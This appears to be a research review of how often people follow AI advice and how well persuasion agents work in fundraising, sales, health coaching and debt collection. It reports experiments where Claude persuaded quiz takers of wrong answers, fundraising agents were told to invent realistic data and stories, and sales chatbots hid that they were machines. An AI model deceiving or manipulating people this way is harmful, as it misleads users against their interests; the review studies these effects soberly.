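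"Played a role" is a broad phrase. Someone who used ChatGPT to edit a cover letter could say it played a role in a career change, and so could someone who asked it for advice and then did the opposite. These figures therefore count people who involved AI in a decision, a larger group than those whose decision it changed.

People are less likely to ask chatbots about elections. In a Pew survey, only 8% of American adults said they had asked chatbots about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

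The Elon survey also found that 22% of users had felt manipulated and 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers. The 22% figure is a poor guide to how often manipulation happens. It may include users who resented some flattery or who suspected, rightly or wrongly, that a product recommendation was an advertisement, and it leaves out anyone a chatbot manipulated without their noticing.

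### People aged 15 to 22

A larger share of young people have asked AI for advice, at least when counting anyone who has ever done so. Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

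In the United States, Britain and Canada, though, nearly half of those surveyed had used AI at most a few times in the past month. About 20% of those surveyed in these countries used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Many of the 68% therefore probably ask only occasionally. Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), so the results may over-represent young people who are often online.

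About a third of teenagers in the United States and Brazil frequently ask chatbots for advice on subjects such as health or college planning, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*. The survey covered nearly 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in late 2025.

Surveys also differ on whether advice counts as companionship. Gallup reports the two separately, while the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Meet the AI Companion Users* (2026) includes asking for advice on relationships or life choices among seven uses that make someone an "AI companion user". That definition covers a person who asks AI just once how to word an apology to a friend.

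### What has grown

To show a trend, researchers have to ask similar people the same question at least twice. Few of the figures above meet that standard, but several series on general use and health do.

ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports KFF's figures for how many adults use AI for health information and advice at least monthly. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* describes how RAND, a research institute, has twice asked adolescents and young adults whether they turn to chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

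| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| American adults who used a language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson) | 52%, early 2025 | 65%, May 2026 |
| American adults who use chatbots (Pew Research Center) | 33%, August 2024 | 51%, June 2026 |
| American adults who use AI for health at least monthly (KFF, in ABC News) | 17%, 2024 | 29%, 2026 |
| Young people who ask chatbots for advice when distressed (RAND, in AAPP) | about 13%, early 2025 | 19%, repeat survey |

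The research organisation NORC has asked American adults twice about using AI for health information. About a quarter had done so in *AI Changing How Americans Access Health Information*. A year later, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users, so the habit is spreading beyond the young.

Pew asked people in 2024 whether they had ever used a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would answer yes to the old question and probably no to the new one, so the real increase may be larger than the 18 points between the two dates in the table. The two-point rise since February 2026, when Pew's figure was 49%, is small enough to be chance.

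Comparing one survey with another is riskier. In May 2026, 65% of Americans told Elon University that they had used a language model in the past week, but a month later only 51% told Pew that they ever use a chatbot. These figures can't both be right if they measure the same activity. They probably differ because of the wording and who took part. People may not think of Copilot inside a word processor as a chatbot, for example, unless someone names it. Pew's own health surveys are also hard to compare because they asked different questions. In October 2025, up to 41% of adults used chatbots for health information at least occasionally, and in June 2026 the figure for eight listed reasons was 34%, so the lower number may not reflect a decline in use.

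The results on life decisions, manipulation and advice-seeking among people aged 15 to 22 each come from a single point in time, as do Pew's list of health reasons and Anthropic's 6%. Anthropic compared older and newer models for sycophancy, but it has not published a comparable count of guidance conversations from an earlier year. AI use is clearly growing, both overall and for health, but these figures cannot show whether advice makes up a growing share of conversations.

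### Agents that do not wait for a question

Personal agents make it even harder to count the people who take advice from AI. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 on its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Their main rival is Meta's agent Muse, which Amazon has blocked from its store. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

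Ten million people is fast growth for a new product, but it is less than 3% of the two countries' population. The figure includes everyone who set up an account, whether or not they let the agent spend money. Other agents may be more common. In the Elon survey, Rainie and Anderson found that 20% of language model users, and 36% of those aged 18 to 29, said they had built a custom AI agent. Those shares are so high that many respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot with saved instructions.

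An AI agent might see that a friend's birthday is coming up and order a present without the user asking what to buy. Anthropic's method would not count this as guidance, because its classifier is designed to detect people asking what they should do. A survey question about asking for advice would also miss it. The share of conversations that seek advice could therefore fall while the share of decisions that AI affects rises. To measure AI's effect on decisions, researchers would need records of what agents proposed, bought and sent, and of how often users rejected their choices.

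## Which AI agents are built to persuade, and how well do they work?

Some AI agents are built to persuade people to do a specific thing, such as donate to a charity, buy a sofa or make a loan payment the same day. These agents are easier to study than general advisers because researchers can count the donations, sales or repayments.

Researchers often measure attitudes or intentions, which are easier to measure than behaviour. After talking to a fundraising agent, for example, a person may think better of the charity (an attitude), say they will give next month (an intention) or hand over money (a behaviour). A change in attitude doesn't reliably lead to a change in behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated. In that work, conversations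 packed with information, which shift opinions well, did less to move people to political action.

| The agent's job | Who sets the goal | Who gains if it works | Where the main evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting false beliefs | Researchers | The user, if the correction is right | Online experiments |
| Fundraising | A charity or its fundraising firm | The cause | Online experiments, one with real money |
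| Greener living | Campaigners or researchers | The public | An online experiment with on-screen choices |
| Health coaching | A clinic, care home or app maker | Mostly the user | Small laboratory studies and written dialogues |
| Sales | The shop | The shop, and the customer if the product suits them | Live websites and phone calls |
| Debt collection | The lender | Mostly the lender | Live phone calls |

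Only the sales and debt-collection agents in these studies dealt with companies' real customers. Researchers recruited the participants in the other four rows.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In the best-known experiment with a belief-correcting agent, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not faded two months later.

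This was a change in attitude, since people rated their own belief. The experiment doesn't show whether people who stop believing in a vaccine plot go on to get vaccinated.

Later work suggests that an agent may not need to rebut anyone's evidence. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, describe a study by Meyer and colleagues in which language models weakened conspiracy beliefs just by getting people to reflect on how uncertain those beliefs were. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether an agent designed to correct false beliefs benefits the public therefore depends on who writes its instructions and whether they have the facts right.

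### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

In February 2025, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz with ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted during each question with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the correct or the wrong answer.

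Some questions were trivia, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Others paired the right answer with a made-up one. For example, one asked which civilisation had no written language, the Incan or the fictitious "Shiamesh". The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each won a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct answers |
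|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% |
| A person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and its advantage was larger for wrong ones. When Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the twelve easiest questions, Claude's lead in persuading people of right answers was small enough to be due to chance, but its lead in persuading them of wrong answers remained.

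People often resisted, however, and got more than half of the questions right even when Claude argued for the wrong answer. They got about 45% wrong, but people who took the quiz alone got about 30% wrong, so Claude added about 15 percentage points. Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by roughly one point per question, perhaps because people noticed that their partner sometimes misled them.

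Realising that the persuader was a machine did not protect people much. The researchers told everyone that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. About 91% of those talking to Claude guessed correctly that it was an AI, but Claude was still more persuasive than the human persuaders.

The study measured something between belief and behaviour, since participants could lose a bonus for a wrong answer. Participants were not asked later whether they still believed in the Shiamesh. The human persuaders were ordinary participants offered a modest prize, so the study doesn't show how well professionals would have done.

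### Fundraising against professionals

In a study of charitable giving by Hackenburg and colleagues, 18 professional canvassers from the British fundraising firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had already raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best.

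The 2,888 potential donors each had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude or, in the comparison group, with a chatbot that discussed a non-political subject. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to persuade only by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to donate, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave.

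The experiment measured what people did with real money, which few studies of AI persuasion have done. The stakes were small, though, because participants were dividing up a pound they had only just received, while AppcoUK's donors had given Save the Children about £36 each. Canvassers also mostly work by speaking, and having to type put them at a disadvantage. In a related study of political opinions, AI did no better than specially coached elite debaters once the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds.

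About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new chance to donate. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people gave. That matters more for a charity that depends on monthly donations than for one that already has the money.

The political studies, in which AI argued with people about British policy questions, show the fading more clearly. Among participants who later answered a follow-up survey, AI initially moved attitudes 12.9 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and human persuaders moved them 7.3 points more. Five to ten months later, AI's effect was down to 1.9 points and the human effect was no longer detectable. These were the effects of a single conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes. An agent that talks to someone every week might have a more lasting effect, but the study did not test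 that.

### Whether an agent's personality affects donations

The fundraising study used one approach for every donor. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of a fundraising agent that differed in manner. Each version combined three traits: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. All eight ran on GPT-4o, used the name Alex and collected for a made-up charity called the Wildlife Protection Foundation. Each of the 360 participants chatted with Alex for three minutes, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

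The amounts collected did not differ reliably among the eight versions. Pessimistic agents, which were instructed to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, collected slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was tiny and of borderline statistical significance.

The agent's personality had clearer effects on how people felt. People who talked to a pessimistic agent were in a worse mood afterwards, trusted it less and thought it less competent. Across the whole study, people who trusted the agent more and thought it more competent gave more, so one might expect pessimism to reduce donations. Genç and colleagues suggest that feeling bad may itself push people to comply, but the difference in donations was so small that it may not need an explanation.

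The result for authority is even weaker evidence about real fundraisers, because many people couldn't tell which version they had. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people who met an optimistic, submissive agent recognised it as submissive. Every participant in the main experiment talked to some version of Alex, so the experiment can't show whether talking to Alex raised donations.

Users may also give more if they think an agent is human, as people did in earlier experiments by Shi and colleagues, which Genç and colleagues cite. Genç and colleagues instructed their own agents to make up realistic data and stories. A charity that did the same with real donors would be manipulating them, whichever personality its agent had.

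### A whale that talks about packaging

Giving an AI agent a visible character and a voice seems to have made more difference than its personality, at least for on-screen shopping. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared four talking avatars with a text chatbot and with no conversation in an experiment with 576 Americans. One avatar was a beluga whale that described what was happening to its Arctic home. The others resembled the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. The researchers told participants in advance that the avatars of public figures were AI simulations with no link to the real people.

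Before and after the conversation, people chose between two products at the same price, one with less packaging, in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. After adjusting for starting scores, people who had talked to an avatar chose between 0.4 and 0.6 more low-packaging products, out of four, than those who had no conversation. The text chatbot had no effect, although it could draw on the same environmental facts. The four avatars, which included a whale and an ordinary woman, did not differ reliably in their effect on these immediate choices.

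Other outcomes changed less. Only the whale improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. It also increased people's intention to buy refillable products over the next week. None of the avatars made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information, or changed their support for climate policy. The whale's personal story was partly about packaging, which may explain why it affected packaging choices and not donations. Participants chose products on a screen and did not buy or receive them.

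About two months later, 287 of the participants came back. Before any conversation that day, those assigned to the whale chose an average of 0.66 more low-packaging products than the group with no conversation. By then, no other avatar had a reliable effect on choices, and the whale's effect on attitudes was no longer clear.

The whale's lead over the average of the other three avatars could be due to chance, so the direct comparison doesn't show that the whale is more memorable than Greta Thunberg. Some participants had also talked to their avatar again in an extra session in August. The follow-up therefore measured the effect of the whole programme and cannot show how long the effect of one conversation with the whale lasts.

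### Getting a patient to physiotherapy

Health coaching is perhaps the clearest case of persuasion on the user's behalf, since most people in physiotherapy want to recover, even when they don't feel like going to a session. The evidence on whether language models can help is thin. *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) studied written conversations between ChatGPT, playing a robot that takes people to their sessions, and an invented elderly patient. The patient's lines were the same in every conversation: the patient was not in the mood, was still not in the mood, had a sore knee, and finally thought it might be flu.

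The patient's excuses became more serious, to test whether the agent would stop persuading when it should. With only basic instructions, the agent encouraged the patient at first, then suggested that the physiotherapist adapt the session to the knee pain, and proposed rescheduling once the patient mentioned flu.

Vonschallen and colleagues then varied the information given to the agent and how it behaved, and asked 27 observers to rate some of the conversations. The observers found the agent more persuasive when its instructions made it assertive or expressive, and when it was given the patient's age and former job. Extra information about the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference, possibly because the model's training already covered them.

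Since there was no real patient, these ratings measure what sounds persuasive to a bystander. Such ratings can be poor predictors of how much effort people make, as the exercise experiment with the voice assistant Ida showed. In addition, the physiotherapy study used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

A text agent may still be useful for health decisions that don't require physical activity. Genç and colleagues cite a study in which people found a chatbot's case for COVID-19 vaccination more convincing than a web page with the same arguments. This study, too, measured opinion, and someone who finds the case convincing may still not book an appointment.

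### Selling to real customers

The best evidence on how AI agents affect behaviour comes from sales, because shops can measure what customers do without having to ask them. In an early field experiment, published by Luo and colleagues in 2019, chatbots rang customers to offer a loan renewal. Customers who did not know they were talking to a machine bought as often as those who spoke to proficient human sellers, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%.

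Conversation doesn't always help either. In *Monologue vs. Dialogue*, Ma, Han and colleagues randomly assigned 90,000 people to receive either a one-way telemarketing message or a call in which an AI could hold a dialogue. The one-way message had an 18.43% higher response rate, though a response is not necessarily a sale.

Written chat has done better. In a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues, a generative AI chatbot that answered shoppers' questions on a large international retail platform raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, and product returns did not get worse. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, summarises that result and reports a much larger trial of Javo, an agent that Tannenbaum's company sells.

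Javo is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, with extra training on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of that training used pairs of a seller's replies from similar points in a conversation. The model learned to prefer the reply that came before progress, such as a stated intention to buy, over the one that came before the customer stalled or left. Other examples taught it not to invent discounts or product claims, and to say it was an AI if asked.

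The trial ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026 and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo, or a general-purpose model with the same chat window, product data and instructions as Javo. On 20 sites, another group could chat with the site's human staff. Each AI agent introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant and, on product pages, greeted visitors unprompted after 25 seconds.

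Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent, with a plausible range of about 5% to 15%. This is the most reliable figure in the study because it includes everyone who could have used the agent, even those who ignored it, and subtracts refunds and cancellations.

Javo turned 11.26% of visitors who started a chat into customers or sales leads, nearly the same as the 11.20% for human staff, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation. However, the human staff used each site's usual chat window, so the visitors who chose to talk to them may have differed from those who chose to talk to Javo. This is less of a problem when comparing the two AI agents, because their windows and greetings were identical. Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than the other agent's, which suggests that training a model on sales conversations makes it better at selling.

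Luo's chatbots lost most of their sales when they disclosed that they were AI, while Javo disclosed this and still performed about as well as people. Shoppers may have become used to chatbots. The settings were also very different, since Javo answered people who had opened a chat window and Luo's chatbots rang people about a loan. The Javo trial didn't include a version that left out the disclosure, so it can't show whether disclosure still reduces sales.

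The trial also can't show whether customers were better off. Returns and complaints stayed within limits the researchers had set in advance, which is evidence against Javo having tricked large numbers of people into buying things, but many people keep purchases they didn't need. Tannenbaum's commercial interest is another reason for someone who doesn't sell the agent to run a similar trial.

### Collecting debts

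Shoppers can close the chat window, and they may benefit from the purchase if the product is good. Debt collectors have to persuade people to do something they would often rather avoid, and AI has done clearly worse than humans at this job.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a large online lender in China that uses both human and AI callers in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*. The AI usually asks the borrower to pay within two hours. If they want longer, it gives them until the end of the day. If they can't pay, it may suggest borrowing from family or friends, and it may mention contacting their emergency contacts, typically parents and colleagues. Its voice is easy to recognise as synthetic.

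The lender's rules created two experiments. Debts of up to 300 yuan, about $42, generally stayed with the AI, while human callers took over larger ones within six days. Borrowers just below and just above that limit should be similar, so any difference in their repayment probably comes from the caller. About a month after the due date, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than humans, on a measure that counts early payments slightly more than late ones. After a year, it was still about 5 points behind.

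The lender also assigned callers at random for some of its larger debts. The AI called half of these borrowers for the first few days and humans called them after that, while the other half heard only from humans. By the fifth day, the AI group was 12 points behind. Once humans took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, then barely changed for the next eleven months.

The AI's first calls seem to have done lasting damage. Borrowers who received them were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments. When an inexperienced human made the first call, the loss disappeared within days, so an ordinary bad start doesn't explain the lasting effect.

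Choi and colleagues think promises may explain this. In the first call that borrowers answered, those who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. People may feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Even after accounting for wages, human callers were better value for the lender than the AI, except on small debts, where the two were about equal.

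The lender introduced this system in 2018, long before today's language models. It sorted what the borrower said into seven categories and gave a matching reply, and it could do little when a borrower just shouted at it. A modern model would handle that conversation much better, but better speech alone may not make borrowers feel more bound by a promise to it.

Language models tested as debt collectors have shown a different weakness. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that they conceded more than human negotiators did. This could benefit borrowers, but a lender would try to train the models to concede less. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduced a test in which the debtors have varied personalities, and most existing models succeeded less than 75% of the time. Neither result shows how much money a language model would recover from real borrowers.

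The law also limits how freely such an agent can talk. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) explain in *Following the Flow the Law Requires* that it must confirm it has reached the debtor before mentioning the debt, say who it is and which creditor it represents, state the amount owed, and avoid prohibited language. They built a Thai calling agent that follows these steps by speaking only sentences from an approved list. This makes it much easier to keep the agent within the law, but the agent loses most of the freedom to improvise that Claude had when raising money for Save the Children.

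## How often do people follow an AI's advice?

Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore knee or a difficult manager are using a system that nobody has instructed to steer them toward a particular choice. Estimates of how often they follow its advice vary widely. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that about three quarters of people said they had followed a chatbot's advice on a personal matter. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people thought highly of an AI's advice about giving to charity, yet gave about as much as people who had no adviser. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies used different measures of following advice.

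### Three ways to measure following

The simplest way to measure how often people follow an AI's advice is to ask them afterwards whether they did what it suggested. Self-report covers actions that researchers couldn't watch, such as apologising to a sister or cutting down on coffee. But people forget, and some give the answer they think the researcher wants.

Researchers can also observe a choice, ideally one where the person has to give something up. If they pay out real money based on what participants decide, anyone who only wants to look generous has to give up money to do so. But these choices are usually small and artificial.

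When people make a judgement in numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone thinks a used bicycle is worth £100, the AI estimates £160, and the person settles on £130. They have moved £30 out of a possible £60, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If they had dropped to £90 instead, the weight would be about −0.17.

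The formula divides by zero if the person's first estimate was already £160, the same as the advice. It is right that this case gives no result, because an adviser who agrees with someone's plan hasn't changed it, even if the person does exactly what the adviser says. Self-reports can still include this case, since the person can truthfully say that they followed the advice.

An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or that half the people adopt it and the other half ignore it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, found something closer to the second pattern. Their participants answered questions on a sliding scale, saw advice and answered again. They changed their answer in only 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers concluded that people first decide whether to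 use advice at all, and only then how far to move.

### The AI Security Institute trial

Luettgau and colleagues ran their trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a subject and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

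In eight versions, the chatbot discussed the chosen subject. The researchers varied these versions by switching three settings on or off: safety-oriented instructions, a push for concrete suggestions, and access to what the person had told the researchers about themselves. The comparison group used a ninth version and chatted about their hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

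By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The difference is 16 percentage points, or 27% in relative terms.

Personalisation was the only setting with a reliable effect. It raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, although the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 points. The trial didn't test whether the effect is larger in ordinary use, but Luettgau and colleagues reasonably suggest that it could be, because a chatbot with a record of hundreds of conversations has far more information about a user than one given a few questionnaire answers.

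A separate analysis by topic, which gives lower figures overall, found that 73.0% of people followed advice about health, 70.5% about relationships and 64.8% about careers. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. It may arise because health advice, such as going for a walk, is easier to follow within three weeks than career advice, such as changing jobs.

Younger people, religious believers, experienced chatbot users and people who found the advice surprising were more likely to report following it. These are correlations, and the researchers warn that the same trait might affect both how someone talks to a chatbot and how readily they take advice.

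The chatbot's advice was mostly sound. A second AI system checked each reply and replaced any that it judged harmful before the participant saw it. The researchers reviewed the blocked replies and found that 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one such reply. The trial shows that people readily follow reasonable suggestions about everyday problems, but it can't show whether they would have rejected bad ones.

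### No lasting benefit

Following the advice did not make people better off than talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the groups no longer differed.

People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of people who had followed advice about a hobby. Those who followed advice may already have been more motivated to change something in their lives. Personalised advice led to slightly better well-being at follow-up than advice without personal information, but no better than the hobby chat.

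The researchers also looked for harm that might not show up in an average. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people moved from below to above the threshold on a short screening questionnaire for depression or anxiety. The rate was similar whether they had discussed their problems or their hobbies.

The advice may still have been useful. A single 20-minute conversation is a small intervention, and a questionnaire about general well-being might not pick up a better night's sleep or a settled argument. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did.

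### What the hobby group reveals about self-report

The 59.5% figure for the hobby group is surprisingly high, since the researchers had told that chatbot only to keep the conversation on the person's hobbies. It still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so people had advice to follow. For example, someone who talked about gardening and then planted the beans the chatbot mentioned had followed its advice.

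Some of the 59.5% were probably people like that gardener. Others may have done something they would have done anyway, such as practising the guitar more often. Some may have said yes because they half remembered the conversation or wanted to be helpful. The trial's results don't distinguish between these groups, and all three are presumably among the 75.6% too.

A 20-minute conversation also contains many suggestions, so a person who acted on one and ignored the rest could fairly say that they had followed the advice. Neither the 75.6% figure nor the 16-point difference therefore measures how many people changed their behaviour because of the AI. The 16-point difference only compares AI advice on personal problems with AI advice on hobbies. To measure the advice's effect, researchers would need to follow people with the same problems but no adviser, and see how many of them started taking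 walks anyway.

### Admired but not followed

In a donation experiment, Maier and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. If someone won, the researchers would divide the money as that person had decided. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, one discussed it with another participant, and one decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

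People rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as better and more convincing. These differences were all around 0.9 standard deviations, which means the average AI adviser scored higher than roughly four out of five human ones. The AI also wrote more, an average of 525 words per conversation compared with the humans' 65, and it more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation.

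| Who people talked to | Average donation out of £97 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the advice had no effect. The group that talked to the AI gave £4.60 less than the group that decided alone, and the published figures imply that the true difference plausibly lies between about £10 less and £1 more. The AI's advice therefore probably didn't raise donations much, but it may have cut them by a third.

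Maier and colleagues found only weak evidence that talking to the AI had no effect compared with deciding alone. The results were 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The evidence that AI and human advisers had the same effect was stronger, with the results 5.2 times as likely if their effects were the same as if they differed.

The AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amounts, which helps to explain why they had similar effects. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it adapted to the person it was advising and suggested little more than a third of that.

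The lottery also weakened the incentive, because participants who expected to lose could choose to be generous without expecting to pay. Even so, the decision could cost them money, unlike a questionnaire rating, and it did not reflect the high ratings for the AI.

An AI can increase donations if it is instructed to. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed Claude to raise money for Save the Children, people gave far more than after a neutral chat. ChatGPT-5.5 had no such instruction, and its system prompt contained a description of the lottery and an instruction to stay on topic.

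### Investors who prefer people but use the AI anyway

Investment experiments have found the opposite mismatch. People said they preferred a human adviser but used the AI's advice just as much. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) describes two experiments at City, University of London, one with 138 people and the other with 578. Participants played an investment game for real money, over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round, they chose how much to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and then made a final choice.

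Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging about 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for humans), but they gave AI and human advice similar weight. The average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning they moved 43% of the way towards the adviser's recommendation.

Musso (2024), in a conference abstract also titled *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, slightly overstates the findings in concluding that people's preferences and their use of advice are independent. People with strong preferences made more use of the adviser they favoured, but most people's preferences were mild and made little difference. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their stated preference for an adviser.

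*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people who had money at stake. Some received investment recommendations from ChatGPT and others from a financial professional. Those who got ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more often and were more satisfied. But when people could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. They seem to have doubted what the AI could do until they read its recommendations.

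How readily people follow a human's advice, however, depends on who gives it. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes an experiment in which 376 people considered a choice between real investment funds. They were more likely to listen to a romantic partner than to an AI alone, whether or not the partner had used AI. In most advice experiments, the human adviser is a stranger, sometimes an untrained one, which makes it easier for the AI to match the human's influence.

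### Do people follow less when more is at stake?

There is only weak evidence that people are more cautious about following an AI's advice when a decision is serious. In the AI Security Institute trial, people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Another AI system rated the stakes by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each suggestion was. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems and least likely to follow it on the most severe ones, though 62% of people with the most severe problems still said they had followed it.

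The problems were not randomly assigned, so the people with severe problems may have differed in other ways. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts varied the stakes in an investment experiment with 384 people. Higher stakes did not change how much weight people gave to AI advice. Participants gave more weight to advice they believed came from a human, but only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned.

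The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. The meta-analysis found that people strongly preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but not when they only had to judge it. They were more open to AI advice when little was at stake.

Both sets of findings may be right, because the meta-analysis compares AI with human advisers, while the trial compares an AI's serious advice with its trivial advice. Someone who finds a lump may much prefer a doctor to a chatbot, but still do what the chatbot says if the doctor has no appointments for several days. If so, high stakes affect which adviser people choose more than whether they listen to the one they have.

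### The type of task

Preferences for human or AI advice vary by subject. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice), and the average was about 63. They preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships, and preferred AI only for technology and software. Yet Luettgau and colleagues found that most people who got relationship advice from an AI followed it.

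Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments give better evidence that the task affects whether people follow advice, because the researchers produced everyone's advice in the same way and varied only its label. They started from the average answer of about 50 earlier participants and, half of the time, shifted it at random towards or away from the correct answer. They told some people that the advice came from a human and others that it came from an AI, and told both groups that it was 80% accurate. They also asked participants whether AI or the average person would be better at the task.

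| Task | Expected to do better | Gain in accuracy, "human" advice | Gain in accuracy, "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a painting's period | AI (66.7% of people) | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Naming the city in a photo | AI (62.0%) | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Guessing income from census data | AI (66.0%) | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Spotting sarcasm | People (80.0%) | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

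People changed their answers more often when the advice's label, "AI" or "human", matched their expectations. They used the "AI" advice more for paintings, cities and incomes, and the "human" advice more for sarcasm. Using "human" advice more for sarcasm didn't improve accuracy, probably because more of that advice was wrong. Once people decided to use a piece of advice, the label made little difference to how much they changed their answers. A smaller experiment with dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion gave similar results.

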